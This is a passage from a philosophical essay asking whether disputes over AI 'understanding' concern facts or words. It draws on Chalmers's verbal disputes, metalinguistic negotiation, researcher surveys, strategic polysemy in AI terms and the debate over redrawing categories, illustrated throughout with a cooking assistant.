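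He was writing about consciousness, not specifically understanding, though he used "conscious" as a stand-in for having feelings, thoughts, attitudes and character traits. His argument also assumes we already know that the robots share our psychology. Nobody knows this about the cooking assistant, so we have much to find out before we need to decide. Accepting it as a member of our community wouldn't automatically make it true that it understands altitude, since members sometimes fail to understand things. We would still judge the assistant partly by how its potatoes turn out.

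Putnam's later Twin Earth argument suggests an objection, that there may be an answer even if usage seems to give none. But chemists still had something to discover about water, whereas in the 1964 case we already know how the robots are built and how their psychology works. We don't know which of these facts "conscious" depends on, and studying the robots further wouldn't tell us.

"Decision" may also be the wrong word. People don't decide that their neighbours have minds, and they might come to treat talking machines the same way without choosing to. In a reply published with Putnam's paper, Rogers Albritton quoted Wittgenstein's remark that his attitude towards another person is an attitude towards a soul, not an opinion that the person has one. Albritton thought that if such robots existed and talked incessantly, we might "helplessly" accept them.

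Noam Chomsky's version makes the decision sound less important. In a passage that the quotation website Quotewise attributes to him, he compares asking whether a computer translates Chinese with asking whether robots can murder or aeroplanes can fly. He describes these as "questions of decision, not fact", about whether to extend a metaphor. Quotewise also credits him with saying that asking whether AI will really think is like asking whether submarines swim. Nintil's *All aboard the Turing Submarine* cites a similar remark by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra and objects that the answer depends on what "swimming" means. If it means moving parts of one's body to get through water, there is a fact about whether submarines do it.

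Whether to say that submarines swim is merely a choice of words. Russian has a verb, *plavat'*, that covers swimming, floating and sailing, and Russian speakers who apply it to submarines don't believe anything about them that English speakers deny. The question of whether a machine understands could be only partly verbal, because we know how submarines move but don't know in the same way how the assistant arrived at its cooking times.

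### Would new usage make the claim true?

The word "computer" has already changed in the way Turing predicted. Rapaport points out that in Turing's 1936 paper it referred only to people who did calculations. By 1950 Turing was distinguishing digital computers from human ones. The later usage doesn't refute someone who said in 1936 that no machine was a computer, because the word now covers more than it did then.

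If "understand" goes the same way, a person who says in 2050 that cooking assistants understand altitude could be right without contradicting somebody who denies it in 2026. Turing's prediction would have come true, but it wouldn't have answered the question people were asking. A change in usage can also correct a mistake, as campaigners against marital rape claimed theirs did. Whether it does seems to depend on why people change. If they start saying that assistants understand because assistants stop getting the potatoes wrong, and because researchers can trace how, they are responding to reasons that speakers already accept. That would be some evidence that the claim is true in the present sense of the word. If they say it only because they are used to hearing kitchen appliances say "I understand", probably only the word's meaning has changed.

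According to the strongest social view, agreement makes a use correct, so the new usage would be correct in either case. Someone who holds this view can say that the word's meaning has changed, but not that one change brought it closer to the truth about machines than the other. This is a problem for the view, because people who argue about whether AI understands don't usually think a successful advertising campaign could prove them right.

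Usage could also move in the opposite direction. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes how people raise the standard for intelligence whenever AI meets it. If people treated "understand" the same way, machines could keep improving and the sentence "machines understand" might never become true.

### What speakers say now

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) provides good evidence about the word "understand" itself. In the months before ChatGPT appeared, it surveyed researchers in natural language processing, the field that studies how computers handle language. It asked whether some model trained only on text could understand language "in some non-trivial sense", given enough data and computing power. Among those who took a side, 51% agreed, and 67% agreed for a model that also had images or sensor data. For text-only models,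 61% of respondents in the United States agreed, compared with 31% of those in Europe.

The survey deliberately left "understand" undefined. Respondents were to answer according to how they thought their community *should* use the word, so the results reflect their views on usage as well as their beliefs about models. Many complained that this made the questions harder, though only 3–5% called any of them ill-posed. Only 36% thought that tests using text alone could, in principle, measure how well a model understands language. Some researchers evidently thought that a model could learn to understand from text but that text-only tests couldn't show whether it had. That is easier to explain if they took understanding to be a state underlying a model's answers than if they defined it as answering well.

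More recent surveys mostly use words related to "understand". *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) reports a 2025 survey of 76 AI practitioners and 212 members of the public. About half the respondents strongly rejected the idea that AI systems are, or will become, capable of thought and consciousness. The survey combined thought and consciousness, and someone could easily reject both and still say that a chatbot understood her question. The sample was also mostly European and far from random.

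People disagree about whether to call machines intelligent. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025) found that researchers were generally sceptical about calling LLM-based systems intelligent, though less sceptical about similar future systems. It also repeats an old complaint that "understanding" is a "wishful mnemonic", a label for what a program's makers hope it does. By contrast, a clear majority of American adults in a 2024 YouGov poll, cited in Montero's *A.I. Is on Its Way to Something Even More Remarkable Than Intelligence*, said that computers were already more intelligent than people or soon would be.

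In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), participants judged how far LLMs have each of 40 mental capacities, such as understanding how others are feeling. Some first watched videos about LLMs, lasting less than five minutes in total, and presenting the models as companions affected the answers. Videos that short couldn't change what people count as a chair. If correct use depends on settled practice, English speakers don't yet have one for applying "understand" to machines, so a cook who says that her AI assistant understands altitude isn't misusing the word, and neither is her husband when he says that it doesn't.

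## Is the disagreement over AI understanding about facts or about a word?

The cook and her husband have both seen the assistant get the egg right and the potatoes wrong. She says it understands altitude, and he says it doesn't. They may disagree about the assistant, or only about what "understand" means.

William James described a dispute over a word in 1907. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving to stay on the opposite side from him, and people disagree about whether he goes round the squirrel. He does if "go round" means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then to its right, behind it and to its left. James thought people had nothing left to argue about once they made this distinction.

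The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), calls a dispute over a sentence verbal if people disagree about what some word in it means and the dispute arises wholly from that disagreement. A dispute can be verbal even if both sides mean the same thing by the word. If both people arguing about the squirrel defer to other English speakers, and English has one settled meaning for "go round", they mean the same thing by it, as Burge's patient and doctor do by "arthritis". One of them is then wrong about what the phrase means, not about what the squirrel did. So even if semantic externalism is true, and "understand" has one public meaning that everybody defers to, a dispute about whether a machine understands could still be verbal.

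### Banning the word

Chalmers proposes a test with three steps:

1. Ban the disputed word.
2. Look for a sentence without it that the two sides still disagree about, where this disagreement is part of the original one.
3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute is at least partly about something other than the word. If there isn't, the dispute is wholly verbal, with one exception.

Roughly, one disagreement is part of another if settling the first either way would settle the second. If the cook and her husband agreed that the new sentence was true, they would agree that the assistant understands, and if they agreed that it was false, they would agree that the assistant doesn't. The new sentence also can't bear on the assistant only through what "understand" should mean, which rules out "People should use mental words in whatever way helps psychologists most."

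The exception is what Chalmers calls vocabulary exhaustion. If a language had only one moral word, "good", banning it would leave people unable to say what they disagreed about, but they would still disagree.

Without the word "understand", the couple might still disagree about any of four claims:

| Claim left over | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| The assistant applies what it prints about altitude to new cases | Tests with unfamiliar foods, altitudes and wordings, compared with measured cooking times |
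| It represents air pressure internally | Altering the suspected internal state, then checking whether the times for eggs and potatoes both change |
| It has experience | No agreed test. Its own reports are weak evidence, because it learned from text full of people's reports |
| It answers for its errors | Whether it withdraws a wrong time, corrects related recipes and keeps to the correction next week. For legal liability, contracts and court rulings |

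The first claim is the easiest to test. The potemkin experiment is a reason for the husband not to be impressed by the egg, but results from older models can't show how well this assistant will do.

If the couple also disagree about what "represents" means, they can ban that word too and ask whether something in the network varies with the altitude the user mentions and affects the cooking times. "Experience" is harder to replace. Someone who tries will probably end up with "conscious" or "what it feels like", so the couple might disagree about a fact that neither can state in other words.

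Suppose the husband thinks that understanding requires experience and the cook doesn't. If they learned that the assistant has no experience, she would still say that it understands altitude, so the discovery wouldn't settle their argument. But if both would accept the result of a good test with unfamiliar foods, they are arguing about the assistant's abilities. Chalmers stresses that a dispute over the same sentence can be verbal between one pair of people and factual between another. Whether the debate about AI understanding is verbal therefore depends on which people are arguing.

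*Whether LLMs “understand” anything is mostly a terminological dispute*, a forum post, divides the claim differently. Someone who says that a model understands a thing might mean that its network encodes a representation of the thing, or that the network has a general ability to reason that covers the thing. Or they might require, in addition to this ability, that the model distinguish its picture of the world from the world, or that it can work through a problem slowly and explicitly, as people do when quick answers fail. The author thought that models obviously met the first description and that none had yet met the last two. The post predates models that reason at length before answering, so its judgment about the last two needs checking again. The author also admits to guessing what other people mean. The division is still useful because all four claims concern what models can do or what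 is inside them, and a person could accept the first and reject the others without being confused about words.

### Could there still be a right answer?

The husband might say, "I agree with you about all four claims, and I still say it doesn't understand." Chalmers finds it hard to see what disagreement remains in such a case, apart from how people use the word or which concept they ordinarily have in mind. Those are questions for linguists and psychologists. An externalist can insist there is a further fact about which of several states is really understanding. Chalmers replies that someone who knows everything about each state except which one the word refers to is missing very little, unless she is interested in language.

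This seems right once people know everything about the states, but nobody does yet. If "understand" names whatever explains why some pupils succeed, the couple would need to find out what that is and whether the assistant has it. They can investigate this without using the word. Chalmers's argument therefore makes it unimportant whether they finally apply the word, but nearly all of the research remains to be done.

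### Arguing for a way of using a word

People can have a real disagreement about a word. In *Varieties of Metalinguistic Negotiation*, Plunkett and Sundell (2023) discuss two people on sports radio who argue about whether the racehorse Secretariat was one of the greatest athletes of the twentieth century. One of them thinks no horse can be an athlete. The two speakers could agree about every race Secretariat ran. Plunkett and Sundell suggest that the speakers are defending conflicting views about what "athlete" *should* mean, at least in their conversation. Plunkett and Sundell call this a metalinguistic negotiation, a dispute in which people use a word in conflicting ways to argue for how it should be used. A dispute about how people actually use a word is different, because a survey could settle it.

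The two sides of a metalinguistic negotiation don't have to want a compromise. The people on the radio may only want to persuade their listeners, while two restaurant owners who disagree about whether their chili is "spicy" have to decide what to put on the menu. Some people argue about whether a hot dog is a sandwich just for fun.

The outcome can have serious consequences. In Chalmers's example, two people may agree about exactly what an interrogator did, but whether their community calls it "torture" can make a grave difference to how people respond. Saying that an AI "understands" can also affect what people do. If a restaurant tells its staff that the assistant understands altitude, they may stop checking the potatoes. If a customer complains, the manager may say that the assistant made a mistake, which draws attention away from whoever chose to rely on it. And people may start to care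 about what happens to a thing they think understands them.

These consequences should depend on different claims in the table. Trusting the assistant with potatoes should depend on how well it handles new cases, holding it responsible on whether it can answer for its errors, and moral concern largely on whether it has experiences. If people settle all three by deciding whether to say "understands", they may feel sorry for an assistant because it gives good cooking times, or refuse to rely on it because it feels nothing.

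Metalinguistic negotiation also weakens the earlier argument about "water", which was that chemists can't have changed the word's meaning because those who called water an element disagreed with those who called it a compound. Plunkett and Sundell point out that people can really disagree even if they mean different things by the disputed word. The chemists probably weren't negotiating over a word, but they could have disagreed without using "water", by arguing about whether anyone could break the liquid in a particular flask down into two gases. So their disagreement doesn't show that they meant the same thing by "water".

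### "We aren't arguing about a word"

The husband will probably deny that he is making a proposal about English. Plunkett and Sundell acknowledge in *Metalinguistic Negotiation and Speaker Error* (2021) that many people would strongly resist this description of their disputes. One reply is that people are often wrong about their own motives and states of mind. That is true, but it makes the description hard to refute, because the husband's denial no longer counts as evidence against it.

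*Metalinguistic Negotiation and Matters of Language*, which answers an objection from Herman Cappelen, contains a better reply. People who negotiate over a word can also disagree about things other than words, and they often care more about those. The husband may be worried about undercooked potatoes and express this by refusing to say "understands". If so, he is right that the argument isn't only about a word.

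One way to check is to ban the word and ask what would change the husband's mind. If a month of perfect potatoes would, he was arguing at least partly about what the assistant can do. If no discovery about the assistant would, it is more plausible that he was arguing about the word. Plunkett and Sundell say they have usually argued only that metalinguistic negotiation is a plausible reading of a particular dispute, and have rarely tried to establish that it is the right one. Anyone who dismisses an argument about AI as verbal needs evidence about the people having it.

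Marques argues in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can’t Do* that metalinguistic negotiation is neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. It can't be the whole of the dispute about AI, because the husband could agree to say that the AI "understands" and still think that nobody should leave it in charge of a kitchen.

### The label "AGI"

People who accept much the same facts about a system have also disagreed over whether it is an artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system with human-level ability across most intellectual tasks. In 2023, researchers who had tested GPT-4 extensively concluded that it could reasonably count as an early and incomplete AGI. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has said that AI systems aren't as smart as a household cat. Nguyen, who cites both, thinks such verdicts conflict because people have different aspects of intelligence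 in mind, such as performance, reasoning, or how efficiently a system uses its resources. He suggests that debates would be more precise if each aspect had its own word. The field never had an agreed definition, since John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" for a workshop proposal that was meant to secure funding and didn't define the term.

But LeCun also said that these systems can't plan or reason well. That is a claim about what they can do, so his disagreement with the GPT-4 researchers is at least partly about facts.

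The same goes for an argument about a benchmark. Suppose two people accept a published table showing that a new system solves nearly every puzzle in a test, but one says the system is AGI and the other says it isn't. If they stop using the term, they may find that they make different predictions, for example about whether the system could learn an unfamiliar office job or whether it would need more practice than a person does. The table doesn't settle these questions, but further tests could.

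If they turn out to agree about all of this too, they disagree only about the label. The label could still matter a great deal, for example if a contract ended on the day a company's system became an AGI. But the parties would have to work out what the contract meant by "AGI", and testing the system on more puzzles wouldn't help them do that.

### Technical terms with everyday force

A word can also have a narrow technical meaning for researchers and a richer meaning for everyone else. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) argue in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* that people who describe AI systems often benefit from this. Polysemy is the ordinary fact that one word can have several related meanings. LaCroix and his co-authors call it strategic when people exploit it for gain, including when the effect was foreseeable but nobody intended to deceive. They coin "glosslighting" for using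 a technical term in a way that evokes its familiar meaning, while being able to fall back on the technical one when challenged.

Their best example is "reasoning". The paper that introduced chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, has "elicits reasoning" in its title but left open whether the network was actually reasoning. "Introspection" is similar. In one influential technical use, a model introspects if it correctly reports a fact about itself that a stronger model can't work out, even with the first model's training data. A reader who knows only the everyday word may imagine the model looking into its own mind.

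*Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* draws its evidence from quoted definitions, company descriptions, headlines and other people's research. This is good evidence that the terms have two meanings and that journalists repeat them without the technical definitions. It doesn't show what readers conclude. To find out, researchers could give people two versions of a news story, one saying that a model "hallucinated" a citation and the other that it printed a false one, and compare which abilities readers attribute to the model. The short-video experiment mentioned earlier found that presenting LLMs as companions affected such judgements, but it didn't test technical terms. LaCroix and colleagues also cite a finding that people who know less about AI are more receptive to it, but this doesn't show that misleading words are the reason.

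The history of "hallucination" complicates this a little. Researchers in text processing used the word as early as 1982 for analyses that were completely wrong but gave no sign of it, and researchers in image processing later used it for outputs that were literally false but sometimes useful. LaCroix and his co-authors can reply that the original reasons for choosing the word don't matter if researchers can now foresee how the public will take it.

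A bigger weakness is that the analysis sometimes assumes an answer to the disputed question. If research showed that a model's intermediate steps serve the same function as a person's reasoning, calling them "reasoning" would be accurate. The complaint is strongest against people who switch meanings when challenged, since they evade the question whichever meaning turns out to fit.

### May people redraw categories as they like?

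If part of the dispute is about how to use "understand", perhaps people can choose what it means. Bloggers associated with the forum LessWrong have argued for years about how free such choices are. In 2008, three years before Chalmers's paper, Eliezer Yudkowsky recommended banning disputed words in his series *A Human's Guide to Words*. But he denied that people can define words any way they like without any drawback. A category is useful because it lets people infer what they haven't observed from what they have. Someone who hears that an animal is a bird can guess that it lays eggs.

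Which inferences matter depends on who is making them. *Conceptual Engineering*, a later post on the forum, uses soil as an example. Gardeners distinguish clay soil from sandy soil because the two hold water differently, and they mostly ignore the colour. Colour matters more to artists who make pictures out of earth.

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander defended more freedom in drawing categories in a 2014 essay, *The Categories Were Made for Man, Not Man for the Categories*. He argued that an ancient king who grouped whales with fish would not be mistaken, because the grouping would suit a government that had to manage fishing. He compared category boundaries to national borders, which can be convenient or unjust but not false. He therefore thought people should consider how a boundary affects those it classifies, and he applied this to the words people use for transgender people's gender.

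Zack Davis objected in a 2019 post, *Where to Draw the Boundaries?*, that this makes it too easy to give up accuracy for other benefits. A political map can leave out all mountains, because it isn't a map of mountains. But someone who leaves Mount Everest off a map of mountains, because a relative died there and the name is painful to see, has made a worse map of mountains.

Applying "understands" to more AI systems could mislead the people who use them. Suppose 80 cooking assistants can explain why altitude matters. Forty of them also apply the explanation well and get 90% of new recipes right, while the other forty get 30% right. If people say "understands altitude" only of the first forty, a cook who hears that her assistant understands altitude can expect it to get a new recipe right 90% of the time. If people extend the word to all eighty, she can expect only (40 × 0.9 + 40 × 0.3) /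 80 = 60%. What she hears is true in the new sense of the word, but if she doesn't know that the word has changed, she will trust the assistant too much and serve more undercooked food.

Alexander's comparison with borders fits this case as long as everyone knows where the new border is. He can also say that some benefits are worth a loss of predictive power. Davis's objection is strongest when people move a word's boundary for reasons unrelated to what listeners use the word to predict, and listeners keep making the old inferences. An advertiser who calls all eighty assistants "understanding" is relying on customers to make those inferences.

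### Splitting, stretching or keeping the word

One remedy is to split the word into "understand₁", for explaining and applying, and "understand₂", for doing so with experience, and then ask whether people disagree about either. *Conceptual Engineering* recommends this for "sound", which can mean a wave in the air or what a listener hears. A tree that falls in an empty forest makes a sound in the first sense only. Splitting works well in a seminar, but advertisers and journalists are unlikely to print the subscripts, and without them readers can't tell which sense is meant.

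Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes broadening the meaning of some mental words instead. Beliefs and desires are attitudes to propositions, such as the proposition that it is hot outside. Researchers who study the inside of an AI system need something like the distinction between belief and desire, because a system that represents certain people as often being denied loans might be describing the world or might have denying them loans as a goal. To avoid arguing about whether the system has a mind, Chalmers suggests "generalized" propositional attitudes, which don't require one. In this sense, even a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have 70 as its goal.

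Researchers can use the generalized terms to describe systems while the argument about minds continues. Chalmers thinks there are several notions close to "belief" and that disputes over which of them is *really* belief are at least partly verbal, though which systems have states of each sort can still be a factual question. But the new terms aren't very informative by themselves. If a thermostat can have generalized beliefs, then learning that a cooking assistant has one about air pressure doesn't tell anyone whether to trust its advice on cooking potatoes. The public may also drop the word "generalized" as easily as it would drop a subscript.

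LaCroix and colleagues prefer plain technical words to mental ones. They revive advice from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who suggested in the 1970s that a programmer should call a part of a program G0034 rather than UNDERSTAND, and then see whether he could convince anyone that it performed part of understanding. This would stop people from using a label in place of an argument. But Chalmers argues that a purely algorithmic description may be too complicated for people to follow and may leave out useful generalisations. For example, "It aims at 70 degrees" describes thermostats with very different mechanisms.

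The remaining option is to keep the ordinary word and state the criteria for it, much as Carnap recommended for explication. A developer could write that the assistant "understands altitude, meaning that it gave correct times for 19 of 20 unfamiliar foods, and we make no claim about experience". A cook can check that and decide whether 19 out of 20 is good enough for her. LaCroix and his co-authors doubt that caveats and footnotes prevent readers from being misled. A criterion many pages away from the word probably wouldn't either, but one in the same sentence has a better chance. If there isn't room, the developer can leave out "understands" and report the cooking results.
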